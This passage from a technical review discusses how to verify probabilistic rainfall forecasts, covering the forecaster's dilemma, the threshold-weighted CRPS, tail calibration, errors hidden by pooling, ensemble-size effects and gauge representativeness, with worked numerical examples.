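Block resampling gives error bars that allow for the dependence between gauges in the same storm. The analyst draws whole days or weeks at random from the record, keeping the data from all gauges, and recalculates the score or diagram for each new sample. Scheuerer drew a thousand samples of whole days, and the 90% intervals were rather wide at high thresholds.

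A very large data set can contain few independent storms. Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, tested a machine-learning model that predicts radar images of rain over Germany up to 30 minutes ahead. Their test set had about 1.5 billion pixel values from only 27 weeks, so they resampled whole weeks 10,000 times to estimate the uncertainty. The model forecast intense rain, about 9.5 mm per hour or more, 0.69 times as often as it occurred, with a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.86.

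Resampling also cannot produce storms that the record lacks. If every fall above 200 mm came from one day, about 37% of the resampled records would omit that day and have no such falls, while the others would contain only that storm. A single year of data also shows little about how much years differ. In the Dutch wind records used in *Improving Statistical Postprocessing for Extreme Wind Speeds using Tuned Weighted Scoring Rules* (Hakvoort, François and colleagues, 2025), the 99th percentile was 16.3 m/s in the winter of 2015–16 and 13.3 m/s in the next.

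Comparing two forecasting systems takes less data than measuring the performance of one, provided that the analyst scores both on the same days. Much of the chance variation in their scores then cancels out. Scheuerer found that tiny score differences between two similar versions of EMOS were clearly significant because the daily differences hardly varied.

Pooling gauges gives more events, though the number of separate storms grows by less than the number of gauges suggests. Pooling can also make the diagram mostly reflect the wetter gauges. Suppose half the gauges record more than 15 mm on 0.9% of occasions and the other half, in drier places, on 0.1%. The pooled base rate is 0.5%, but nine in ten events come from the wetter half. The forecasts could be badly miscalibrated at the drier gauges without much effect on the diagram.

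A locally defined threshold makes the event about equally common at every station. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), a comparison of GraphCast with a high-resolution American model, uses the 99th percentile of rainfall at each station, and the 99.9th as a harder test. For daily totals, the 99th percentile gives each gauge three or four events a year. The disadvantage is that the threshold is a different amount of rain in different places, perhaps 8 mm in a dry valley and 60 mm on a mountain, and an engineer who wants to know when a drain will overflow needs a fixed amount.

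### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring forecasts only on the days when heavy rain fell rewards forecasts that exaggerate the chance of heavy rain. People judge forecasts in a similar way when they ask, after a flood, whether the forecast for that day was good.

Suppose heavy rain falls on 10 of 1,000 days, all of them among 200 unsettled days that forecasters can identify in advance. A calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance on the unsettled days and 0% on the others. An alarmist gives 60% on the unsettled days. A third forecaster always says 0%.

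| Forecaster | Brier score, 10 heavy-rain days only | Brier score, all 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated (5%) | 0.90 | 0.0095 |
| Alarmist (60%) | 0.16 | 0.0700 |
| Always 0% | 1.00 | 0.0100 |

The alarmist looks by far the best on the heavy-rain days because the 190 false alarms do not count. Someone who forecast 100% every day of the year would get a perfect score on those days. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem, which is that forecasters can either state what they believe and look bad after every disaster, or exaggerate and look good.

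Counting the heavy-rain days more heavily, instead of dropping the others, has a weaker version of the same effect. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and issues x, and days with heavy rain count w times as much, the expected score is

w q (1 − x)² + (1 − q) x²,

which is lowest at x = wq / (wq + 1 − q). With w = 10, a forecaster who believes the chance is 5% does best by saying 34%. For a whole distribution with density g, multiplying the score by a weight w(y) that depends on the observed amount makes the best forecast proportional to w(y)g(y) instead of g(y). The score is then no longer proper, even if the original score was.

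Lerch and colleagues show the effect on forecasts of amounts in a simulation with 10,000 cases. The observations follow a standard normal distribution, and the ideal forecaster can predict about a third of their variance. A second forecaster always issues the long-run distribution. An "extremist" adds 2.5, or two and a half standard deviations of the observations, to the ideal forecast. The last column uses the threshold-weighted CRPS, explained below.

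| Forecast | CRPS, all cases | CRPS, only the highest 5% of observations | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run distribution | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores best on the highest 5% of observations, partly because an ideal forecast looks too low whenever the outcome was extreme. In this simulation, when the observation is 2, the ideal forecast is centred on 0.67 on average. Extreme outcomes usually depend partly on unforeseeable chance, so this gap is not a fault in the forecast. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) explains that sorting cases by outcome biases the evaluation even of calibrated forecasts. Sorting them by forecast, as a reliability diagram does, avoids this bias.

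The dilemma depends on how predictable the event is. When the ideal forecaster in the simulation knew nearly everything in advance, its forecast also scored best on the extreme cases. Local downpours are hard to predict, so judging forecasts only on extreme cases is most misleading for them.

### Test sets with too much rain

Researchers can make the same mistake without explicitly limiting their evaluation to wet days. Most images in a radar archive show little or no rain, so developers of short-range rain forecasts often build data sets in which rainy cases are over-represented. Metzl and colleagues measured how this affects a model's evaluation. They tested one model on two sets of 122,644 sequences from the same months, one drawn at random and one in which sequences with more rain were more likely to be included. The table gives the forecast frequency of rain divided by the observed frequency,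 so a value above 1 means the model forecast rain too often.

| Rain intensity | Random test set | Rain-rich test set | Rain-rich set, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above about 0.1 mm per hour | 1.54 | 0.69 | 1.54 |
| Above about 2.6 mm per hour | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Above about 9.5 mm per hour | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

The model forecast light rain about 50% too often, but on the rain-rich set it appeared to forecast light rain 30% too rarely. The slope of the rank histogram also reversed. A developer who relied on the rain-rich set would have added rain to a model that already had too much.

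Weighting each sequence by the inverse of its chance of inclusion corrects the scores. For example, a dry sequence that had a 0.4% chance of inclusion should count 250 times. This works only if every sequence had a known, nonzero chance of inclusion, which rules out collections of hand-picked storms.

Training on rain-rich data is easier to defend. On the random test set, the model trained this way had a better threshold-weighted CRPS than one trained on random data (0.627 against 0.661), although it overforecast light rain more (1.54 against 1.38). Metzl and colleagues therefore advise developers to test and tune on representative data even when they train on something else. Angus and colleagues made a milder selection of the same kind in their Indian trial by using only rainy days.

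### The threshold-weighted CRPS

The remedy is to give more weight to the high thresholds and keep all the days. The CRPS adds up the Brier scores at every threshold, so leaving out the low thresholds is simple:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ w(t) ( F(t) − 1{y ≤ t} )² dt,

where w(t) is 1 for amounts t above a chosen level u and 0 below it. Because w depends on the threshold t and not on the observed amount y, the score stays proper.

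In the earlier CRPS example, the three ensemble members forecast 0, 1 and 5 mm, and the gauge collected 3 mm. With u = 2 mm, the part of the integral between 2 and 3 mm contributes 4/9 × 1 = 0.444 mm and the part between 3 and 5 mm contributes 1/9 × 2 = 0.222 mm, so the score is 0.667 mm. Raising every value below 2 mm to 2 mm and calculating the ordinary CRPS gives the same answer. Had the gauge stayed dry, the ensemble would have scored 0.333 mm because of its 5 mm member. This penalty for false alarms is missing when the analyst looks only at heavy-rain days. The penalty is also why the extremist again ranks last in the final column of the simulation table.

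The score is the same for two forecasts that agree above u, however much they differ below it, so it should be used alongside the ordinary CRPS. A weight that increases gradually with the amount of rain avoids the sharp cut-off at u.

The threshold-weighted CRPS also separates forecasts poorly. In the simulation, the ideal forecast beat the long-run distribution by 19% on the CRPS but by only about 5% on the threshold-weighted version. Lerch and colleagues examined how often a statistical test picks the correct forecast over one whose tails are too heavy, with the sample size chosen so that about five observations fell in the tail. At extreme thresholds, tests with the unweighted logarithmic score had much more power than tests with weighted scores. They attribute this to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, under which the most powerful test uses the full likelihood when one of the two forecasts is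 the true distribution. In practice neither forecast is exactly true, so the result is a reason not to expect too much from weighting, but it does not rule weighting out.

When forecasts are compared with stations point by point, a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place counts as both a miss and a false alarm. A smoother forecast partly avoids this. In *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, GraphCast had the better threshold-weighted CRPS at all lead times in the point-by-point comparison. The high-resolution model was better at short lead times when both models were allowed similar neighbourhoods around each station.

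*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes a version that removes the biases of single forecasts before scoring them. This version measures how well a model could forecast extremes after correction, so it can't show whether a service's published probabilities are right.

No proper score can reliably detect a wrong tail. Suppose the true chance of more than 100 mm is 0.01%, and the excess over 100 mm is exponentially distributed with a mean of 20 mm. A forecast that is correct up to 100 mm but gives higher amounts zero probability has an expected CRPS only 0.0001² × 10 mm, or a ten-millionth of a millimetre, worse than that of the true distribution. Typical CRPS values are around a millimetre, so no archive could reveal the difference. Threshold weighting doesn't help, because it leaves the difference unchanged. Brehmer and Strokorb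 proved the result for proper scores in general, and *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2025) shows that using several scores at once does not get around it.

### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues propose checking the tail directly, with two questions about a high threshold t. The first is whether the amount passes t as often as forecast. The occurrence ratio is

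(number of days with Y > t) / Σ ( 1 − Fᵢ(t) ),

where the sum adds up the forecast chances of passing t over all days. If the chances of more than 15 mm add up to 40 and the gauges pass 15 mm 60 times, the ratio is 1.5 and the forecasts are too low.

The other question is whether the amounts above t have the right distribution. For each day that passes t, the excess PIT is

z = ( F(Y) − F(t) ) / ( 1 − F(t) ).

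When t is zero, this is the wet-day PIT from the section on rainfall amounts. If t is 15 mm, a forecast gives a 98% chance of 15 mm or less and a 99.5% chance of 25 mm or less, and 25 mm falls, then z = (0.995 − 0.98)/(1 − 0.98) = 0.75. The values of z should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the amounts recorded above t tend to be larger than the forecasts imply.

A single plot can combine both checks. For each s between 0 and 1, it shows the number of days with rain above t and z at most s, divided by the sum of the forecast chances of exceeding t. The curve should follow the diagonal. Forecasts are probabilistically tail calibrated if the curve approaches the diagonal as t rises towards the highest possible amount. With real data, the analyst has to stop at a threshold that still leaves enough cases.

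Both checks are necessary. A forecast that always gives half the true chance of exceeding t, but the right distribution above it, fails only the occurrence check. In another of their examples, the forecaster issues calm and stormy forecasts in the right long-run proportions, but on days unrelated to the actual weather. On average, the threshold is exceeded as often as forecast, but the excess is usually much larger than that day's forecast implied, so the check of z fails. Ordinary PIT calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration or follow from it. A forecast of the long-run distribution every day passes both tail checks, just as it passes the ordinary ones.

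Their case study is the most direct evidence on EMOS and heavy rain. It used one-day forecasts from the European Centre's 51-member ensemble for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, which gave 81,548 forecast-observation pairs. They fitted two versions of EMOS, one with a logistic distribution censored at zero and the other with a censored GEV, by minimising the CRPS on 20 years of reforecasts. The thresholds were 5, 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 97th, 99th and 99.5th percentiles.

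The raw ensemble was strongly miscalibrated in the tail, and more so at higher thresholds. Some of this was inevitable because a raw ensemble gives zero probability to amounts above its highest member. Smoothing the ensemble into a continuous curve improved calibration in the tail but worsened it overall. The logistic EMOS improved on the raw ensemble, but its tail was far too light. The GEV version was calibrated both overall and in the tail. Thresholds based on each station's climate led to similar conclusions.

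The logistic version nevertheless had a CRPS about 1% better. A service that chose by CRPS alone would have picked the version whose heavy-rain probabilities were wrong.

The evidence for the GEV method is mixed. The p-values for its excess distribution were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 at 5, 10 and 15 mm, and those for its occurrence ratio were 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04. The other methods had p-values of zero on both tests at 10 and 15 mm. The tests assume independent cases, but some cases share a storm, which makes all these p-values too small. However, only about 400 cases exceeded 15 mm, compared with about 2,400 for 5 mm, so a calibration error of the same size is harder to detect at 15 mm. The study supports the GEV tail up to about 15 mm but provides no evidence about it at 50 mm.

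### Borrowed strength and damped extremes

EMOS uses data from days with lighter rain to make up for the scarcity of heavy-rain data. With these additional data, Scheuerer's forecasts were reliable at 15 mm and had good resolution. Scheuerer warned that testing higher thresholds would need a much larger data set, and that the equations might then need extra predictors, such as the highest amounts forecast nearby. Comparing the logistic and GEV curves shows how much this approach depends on choosing the right distribution family.

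RainForests, which does not fit such a curve, tends to pull a confident forecast of heavy rain back towards ordinary amounts. Extreme rain fell along the New South Wales coast from 1 to 3 July 2025, and Esperson and Trotta compared one-day-ahead forecasts of it with satellite estimates. The uncorrected AIFS and HRES forecasts matched the storm's shape and intensity better than the corrected ones, which predicted much less rain. The corrected AIFS forecasts kept more of the rain than the corrected HRES forecasts.

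This one day doesn't show a failure of calibration, because it was picked for its extreme rain. Selecting days that way creates the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a model forecasts 200 mm on ten days, and the gauge collects 200 mm on three of them and 60 mm on the other seven. The average is 102 mm, so a well-calibrated forecast for those days has a mean of 102 mm. On the three days with 200 mm, a map of forecast means will look badly damped. A map of the chance of more than 150 mm would show 30%, which is a very strong warning. A fair test uses every day on which the raw forecast was very high, including the days when little rain fell.

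Some of the damping was probably a real fault, though. The storm was among the wettest events in the training and test data together, and the training period was only seven months. Decision trees also give the same output for every value beyond their last split, so if the training data had few forecasts above 100 mm, the output may be the same for 120 mm and 250 mm. The output of EMOS's linear equations keeps changing as the forecast rises, but whether it changes by the right amount is equally untested at 200 mm.

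### Training for the tail

If the CRPS can give a better score to a curve with the wrong tail, the coefficients could be fitted with the threshold-weighted CRPS instead. The detailed trials so far are for wind speed. In *Improving probabilistic forecasts of extreme wind speeds by training statistical post-processing models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) fitted EMOS to 48-hour forecasts for 124 British stations, training on 21 months of data and testing on the next 15.

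Their first experiment shows why the score has to be proper. They weighted the CRPS by the observed wind speed, as some machine-learning studies weight their errors. The resulting forecasts had a 26% better CRPS than the ordinary fit on the windiest tenth of cases. But over all cases, they predicted winds that were much too strong, and their Brier score for the occurrence of strong wind was 18% worse.

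Training with the threshold-weighted CRPS avoided this, but the gains were small. With the threshold at the local 80th percentile, that score improved by about 0.8% on average, and at the 90th percentile by about 1.3%. The ordinary CRPS got worse by 3.6% with a truncated bell curve and by 2.9% with a truncated logistic curve at the 90th percentile. The more a fit gained in the tail, the more it lost elsewhere. A mixture of the two scores,

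CRPS + γ × twCRPS,

was a better bargain. With γ = 20 and the bell curve, it kept nearly all the gain in the tail and lost only 1.6% on the CRPS.

Training for the tail improved the threshold-weighted score consistently only when the fit pooled enough stations, and a threshold at the 90th percentile required more stations than one at the 80th. Fits to single stations scored little better, although their tail calibration generally improved. All the versions lost skill near the 99th percentile, where flood forecasters would most like better forecasts.

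The trade-off between ordinary and extreme cases arises because the model is imperfect. If its distribution family and equations could describe the truth exactly, the true coefficients would minimise both scores. Hakvoort and colleagues found some support for this in Dutch wind forecasts. Their linear EMOS, fitted only to speeds above 12 m/s, did better above 15 m/s, but its Brier scores at moderate speeds were up to about 50% worse. A neural network with a carefully tuned weight matched the ordinary network up to 12 m/s and improved on it above that. The linear model fitted to high speeds still had the best scores above 17 m/s, but all comparisons above 15 m/s were very uncertain.

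Rain would probably make the conflict worse. In a censored curve, the same parameters set the chance of a dry day and the chance of heavy rain, so a fit that ignores everything below 10 mm may get the chance of a dry day wrong. One workaround is to fit the heavy-rain probabilities with a mixed score and rescale them to match a separate PoP, as described earlier. Thakur and colleagues list tuning for heavy rain as future work for their Indian network.

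## When a calibration diagnostic misleads

The main difficulty with heavy rain is that there are too few cases, but a diagnostic based on hundreds of thousands of forecasts can mislead too. Errors can cancel when they are averaged over many places, seasons and kinds of weather. The ensemble's size and the rain gauges also affect a diagram in ways that look like faults in the forecast.

### Errors that cancel

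Suppose a service forecasts 50% every day for two regions, and rain falls on 75% of days in one and 25% in the other. If both regions supply equally many forecasts, rain follows half of them, and the pooled point lies on the diagonal of the reliability diagram. The forecasts are calibrated by the usual definition, but they are too low in the first region and too high in the second. The earlier forecasts that were calibrated over the year but not in summer had the same fault.

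This is conditional miscalibration, where the forecasts match the observed frequencies overall but not within some group of occasions that the forecaster could have identified in advance. Statisticians call forecasts that stay calibrated within many such groups multicalibrated. Resin and colleagues leave this stricter property out of their hierarchy because they consider only definitions that use the forecast and the outcome. A reliability diagram also uses only the forecast and the outcome, so it cannot show a fault that depends on the region unless the analyst draws a separate diagram for each region.

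Such faults occur in real rain forecasts. Hamill and colleagues found that the raw ensemble of the European Centre (ECMWF) forecast significant rain too often over the United States between 12:00 and 00:00 UTC, roughly the American daytime, and much less so in the other half of the day. A diagram that combined both periods would show a moderate error that fits neither. In a 2020 technical memorandum, ECMWF checked a model of how temperatures at single stations scatter around the area average. The PIT histogram for August 2018 was nearly flat, but when the cases were split into cool, middle and warm thirds, the histograms for the cool and warm thirds sloped in opposite directions.

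The average coverage of prediction intervals can hide errors in the same way. Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, point out that an interval of fixed width can have the right coverage on average without adapting to the situation. For example, an interval of 0 to 12 mm might contain the observed rainfall on 98% of quiet days but only 58% of unsettled ones. If one day in five is unsettled, the interval contains the rainfall on 90% of all days.

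Rain forecasts are naturally grouped by region, season, time of day and weather type, but splitting the record leaves few cases in each group. Three years of daily forecasts at one gauge give about 1,100 cases. Four seasons and five weather types leave about 55 in each group, and ten probability bins leave five or six in each bin. At a forecast of 30%, a bin of five has a standard error of 20 percentage points. When Pic and colleagues tested the rank histogram at each grid point, they had one year of forecasts and 18 possible ranks. Each rank should occur only about 20 times at a point, give or take four, so a point that passes the test may still be moderately miscalibrated.

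The choice of groups can also make a sound forecast look faulty. An analyst who assigns weather types after the event runs into the forecaster's dilemma, because the surprise storms all end up in the stormy group. Grouping a raw ensemble by its own forecasts is also risky. *Rank histograms of stratified Monte Carlo ensembles* shows with simulations and mathematical arguments that a sound ensemble can appear inconsistent with the observations because the analyst split the cases. For example, suppose a single member and the observation are independent draws from the same distribution every day. On the half of days when the member is above the distribution's median, the observation falls below the member 75% of the time, because the member was high only by luck.

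A simple check is to compare the average forecast with the frequency of rain in each group, using groups that were known when the forecast was issued. This comparison uses all 55 cases at once and has a standard error of about six or seven points, small enough to detect the 25-point errors in the two regions. It would miss a five-point error, and with 20 groups, about two will fall outside their 90% bars by chance.

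### Flat histograms from faulty forecasts

Thomas Hamill warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that unreliable ensembles can produce a flat rank histogram. Gneiting and colleagues turned his example into a simulation with 10,000 cases. Each day's observation is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that changes from day to day. A master forecaster assigns each day's forecast to one of three students at random. The first sets the mean 0.5 too high, the second sets it 0.5 too low, and the third gets the mean right but uses a standard deviation of 1.3. The table gives the share of observations that fall in each fifth of the forecast distribution, from lowest to highest.

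| Forecasts | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too high | 36.6% | 23.1% | 17.7% | 13.6% | 9.0% |
| Too low | 9.0% | 13.6% | 17.7% | 23.1% | 36.6% |
| Too wide | 13.7% | 23.4% | 25.8% | 23.4% | 13.7% |
| All three together | 19.8% | 20.0% | 20.4% | 20.0% | 19.8% |

Every forecast is wrong, but the distribution of the pooled PIT values differs from a uniform one by at most 0.0032. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need about 180,000 independent cases to detect this difference. In real rain forecasts, the students could correspond to three weather patterns, such as westerly winds, when the model is too wet, easterly winds, when it is too dry, and calm days, when it is too uncertain.

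The first two rows illustrate Hamill's other warning, that conditional bias can produce a U-shaped histogram. When the two are pooled, 22.8% of observations fall in each outer fifth of the histogram and 17.7% in the middle fifth, although both students' forecasts have exactly the right spread. Widening the distributions would only add a second error, as in the earlier example with wrong dry probabilities.

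Checking marginal calibration reveals the master forecaster's errors without grouping the forecasts. On average, the forecasts give a 2.6% chance of a value above 3, but only 1.7% of observations are that high. A separate histogram for each weather pattern then shows which forecasts are biased and which are too wide.

### Skill that comes from pooling climates

Pooling two regions with different climates can create false skill, as pooling the two halves of the year did earlier. Suppose the regions have base rates of 10% and 70%, and a forecaster always issues each region's own rate. The Brier score is 0.09 in the first region and 0.21 in the second, or 0.15 on average if both have the same number of forecasts. A constant forecast of the pooled rate, 40%, scores 0.24. The skill score is therefore 37.5%, although the forecaster knows nothing about the weather on any particular day. The reliability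 term is zero, and the resolution term is 0.09, all of it from the difference between the two base rates.

Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine a planet with two small islands where weather forecasting is impossible. Each island's forecast is a set of random draws from its own climate, and the event is a temperature above zero. The skill score is correctly zero when the islands have the same climate, but it rises steadily as their mean temperatures move apart. If one mean is a standard deviation above zero and the other a standard deviation below, the event occurs on 84% of days on one island and 16% on the other, and the reported skill is about 46%.

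This false skill also hides real differences between forecasts. Suppose one system scores 0.15 across the two regions and a better one scores 0.14. Measured against the pooled rate, their skills are 37.5% and 42%, a modest difference. Measured against the regions' own rates, their skills are zero and 7%, so only the better system has any information about the day's weather.

Using each region's own base rate in the reference removes the false skill, but regions with different base rates still get unequal weight. Suppose two regions of equal size have base rates of 2% and 40%, and the forecasts have no skill in the first and 30% skill in the second. The reference scores are 0.0196 and 0.24, so the wetter region contributes 92% of the total, and the combined skill is 28%, compared with a plain average of 15%. Hamill and Juras therefore also suggest averaging the skill calculated in each group.

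Their test on real rain used the equitable threat score, which rates yes-or-no forecasts by their hits after subtracting the hits expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for random ones. For forecasts of more than 5 mm in 24 hours over the contiguous United States, in January and February of 1979 to 2003, the score was about 0.415 when they pooled all grid points. It was about 0.28 when they calculated it separately for six classes of grid points with similar base rates and averaged the results. Pooling therefore produced about a third of the apparent quality, and using more classes made little further difference.

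Pooling affects reliability diagrams too. The "no skill" line on an attributes diagram assumes the same base rate for every forecast, so it is misplaced when the points mix wet and dry regions. Hamill and colleagues describe an extreme case where half the forecasts are 100% for places where it always rains and half are 0% for places where it never does. The diagram is perfect even though the forecasts have no skill over the local base rates. When they scored the raw ensembles within ten classes of base rate, the forecasts had little or no skill, and often negative skill.

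The stricter method also has drawbacks. In a desert, forecasting almost no chance of heavy rain is right nearly every time, so a small wet bias there gives strongly negative skill. The plain average counts that region as heavily as a rainy one. Small classes also make the scores noisy. Estimating a class's base rate from the same short record used for scoring makes the reference look better than it would on new data, which understates the forecast's skill.

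Hamill and Juras recommend an easy test that any study can report. The analyst replaces the forecasts with the local base rates and runs the same scoring program. If the resulting skill score is not zero, that much of the published skill may come from the climate alone.

### A sound ensemble that looks overconfident

In a perfect ensemble, the members and the real weather are draws from the same distribution, so nobody could tell the observation from another member. Its raw relative frequencies are still imperfect, because a small sample scatters. If the true chance of rain is 30%, ten members give a count of exactly three only 27% of the time. They give one or none 15% of the time, and five or more also 15% of the time. For a true probability p and m members, the scatter adds

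p(1 − p)/m

to the expected Brier score. Here that is 0.21/10 = 0.021, which raises the score from 0.210 to 0.231.

The scatter also flattens the reliability diagram. If the true chance were 30% every day, it would rain on 30% of the days with no wet members and on 30% of the days with six, so the curve would be a horizontal line. If the true chance is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, it rains on (k + 1)/12 of the occasions when k of ten members are wet. The table compares this with the result for 50 members.

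| Share of members with rain | Observed frequency, 10 members | Observed frequency, 50 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 2% |
| 20% | 25% | 21% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 75% | 79% |
| 100% | 92% | 98% |

A developer might read the middle column as evidence that the members are too alike and add spread to an ensemble that needs none. But a reader who trusts the raw 0% forecast is still misled, because it rains on one in twelve of the days that receive it. Resin and colleagues prove more generally that a random sample from the true distribution is marginally calibrated but not auto-calibrated, so the members can be sound even when the probabilities computed from them are not.

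Recalibrating the counts recovers only part of the lost skill. In this example, the true probabilities would score 0.167, the raw counts score 0.183, and the recalibrated counts score 0.181. Five sixths of the gap between the raw counts and the true probabilities is lost resolution, because counting ten members as wet or dry cannot separate a 40% day from a 50% day. A method that uses the members' rainfall amounts, such as EMOS, can recover some of that resolution.

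To compare ensembles of different sizes, an analyst can subtract f(1 − f)/(m − 1) from each squared error, where f is the raw relative frequency. On average, this removes exactly the p(1 − p)/m term. The adjusted score suits a developer who wants to know whether the model is sound. The ordinary score is right for a published probability, since the published forecast includes the scatter.

To find out why a reliability curve is too flat, the analyst picks one ensemble member at random each day, treats it as the observation, and draws the reliability diagram of the remaining members against it. This shows how flat the curve would be for a sound ensemble of nearly the same size. The real curve is evidence of a fault in the model only if it is flatter than this one.

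Runs of similar weather can also make a sound forecast look biased. In *On the Effect of Correlations on Rank Histograms*, Marzban, Wang and colleagues simulated series of 1,000 forecasts and observations from the same distribution, with a correlation of 0.7 from one case to the next. One series gave a rank histogram with a clear slope, the usual sign of bias, but the histograms from 20 repetitions scattered around a flat one. With that correlation, 1,000 cases hold about as much information about bias as 180 independent ones. For temperature and wind forecasts at 90 American stations, they resampled whole seasons and plotted the range of results for each rank, which shows whether a slope is larger than chance would produce.

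### What the gauge measures

The simplest error is to compare a forecast of one event with observations of another. In the earlier GEV example, EMOS gave a 57.7% chance of any rain and a 51.3% chance of at least 0.25 mm. An analyst who checks the first number against an American gauge, which counts nothing below 0.25 mm, will find an apparent wet bias of more than six percentage points even if the forecast is perfect. Trace amounts, which are too small to measure, cause a similar problem. Some data files record them as zero and others as a small positive number, which changes the frequency of "any rain".

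Many automatic gauges collect rain in a small bucket that tips each time it fills. If the bucket holds 0.2 mm, a day with 0.15 mm is recorded as dry. Suppose a calibrated forecast gives a 40% chance of at least 0.1 mm, and one wet day in ten brings less than 0.2 mm. The gauge then records rain on 36% of the days, and the point on the reliability diagram falls below the diagonal. At a threshold of 1 mm this error largely disappears, because 1 mm takes five tips and a fraction of a tip seldom changes whether the recorded total reaches the threshold.

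Wind carries some of the rain, and a larger share of the snow, past a gauge's opening, an error called undercatch. A gauge that catches 90% of what falls reads 0.95 mm after a fall of 1.05 mm and 45 mm after a fall of 50 mm. EMOS trained on such a gauge learns to predict its readings, so its forecasts can be calibrated against the gauge but too low for the amount that actually falls. A diagram based on the same gauge cannot reveal this bias.

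The mismatch between a point and a grid box is usually larger. Ben Bouallegue, Haiden and colleagues (2020), in *Accounting for Representativeness in the Verification of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts*, measured its effect on the European Centre's ensemble, which then had a grid of about 18 km. They worked in three steps:

1. They compared single gauges with the average of at least five gauges in the same square, using about 5,000 European observations a day from four months of 2018.
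2. They fitted a censored, shifted gamma distribution to the amount at a point, given the area average. For an 18 km square with average x, its mean is x + 0.02 mm, its standard deviation is 2√x and its shift is 0.02 mm.
3. They replaced each ensemble member with a random draw from the distribution for that member's amount, and scored the ensemble against ordinary weather stations in the summer of 2018.

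The fit uses no forecasts, so it cannot correct the model's own errors, and any improvement comes from accounting for the mismatch in scale. One day ahead, the CRPS improved by 12% and the Brier score for 1 mm by up to 22%. The CRPS gain was no longer significant after day seven, because by then the uncertainty about the weather is much larger than the difference between a point and its surroundings. Five days ahead, the reliability curve for 1 mm moved closer to the diagonal while the trade-off between hits and false alarms stayed the same, so the gain came from calibration. At 20 mm the curve hardly changed, and only a better model or post-processing can remove the remaining faults.

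Setting the scatter from radar and a fine-grid model instead of the dense gauges lowered the 12% to 9%. The 9% figure is probably safer, since an average of five gauges is uncertain and exaggerates how far single gauges differ from it. The study also assumes that gauge errors such as undercatch are small compared with the mismatch in scale.

The fitted distribution also shows the effect of raising the threshold from 0.1 to 1 mm. The table gives the chance that a gauge exceeds each threshold when the 18 km average is known exactly.

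| Average over the grid box | Gauge above 0.1 mm | Gauge above 1 mm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 33% | 14% |
| 2 mm | 81% | 48% |
| 10 mm | almost 100% | 99% |

Suppose every member correctly forecasts a box average of 0.5 mm. With a 0.1 mm threshold, the raw probability is 100% but only a third of gauges reach the threshold, so the ensemble looks far too wet. With a 1 mm threshold, the raw probability is 0% but 14% of gauges exceed 1 mm, so the ensemble looks too dry. If the box average is 2 mm, the raw probability is 100% at both thresholds, which is too high by 19 percentage points at 0.1 mm and 52 at 1 mm. Raising the threshold avoids most of the trouble with trace amounts and small buckets, but the mismatch in scale between box averages and gauges then affects light rain instead of drizzle.

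The mismatch between grid-box averages and point gauges explains part of the raw ensemble's miscalibration, but the miscalibration still matters because a rain probability refers to a point. Accounting for the mismatch helps developers distinguish a fault in the model from an effect of the grid. The mismatch can also hide a fault. Ben Bouallegue and colleagues note that a coarse ensemble that looks reliable against gauges may have too much spread for the area averages it predicts, and that this excess makes up for the missing variation within the box.

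Two comparisons help to locate the cause. The first repeats the reliability diagram at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1 mm with the same forecasts, so it needs no extra data. If a wet bias disappears once the threshold exceeds the gauge's smallest measurement step, that suggests the gauge is the cause. The second scores the forecasts against area averages as well as single gauges, where the network is dense enough. Hamill and colleagues found somewhat better reliability and skill when they averaged the observed rain over the model's 1° boxes. Any miscalibration that remains after such averaging is more likely to come from the model.
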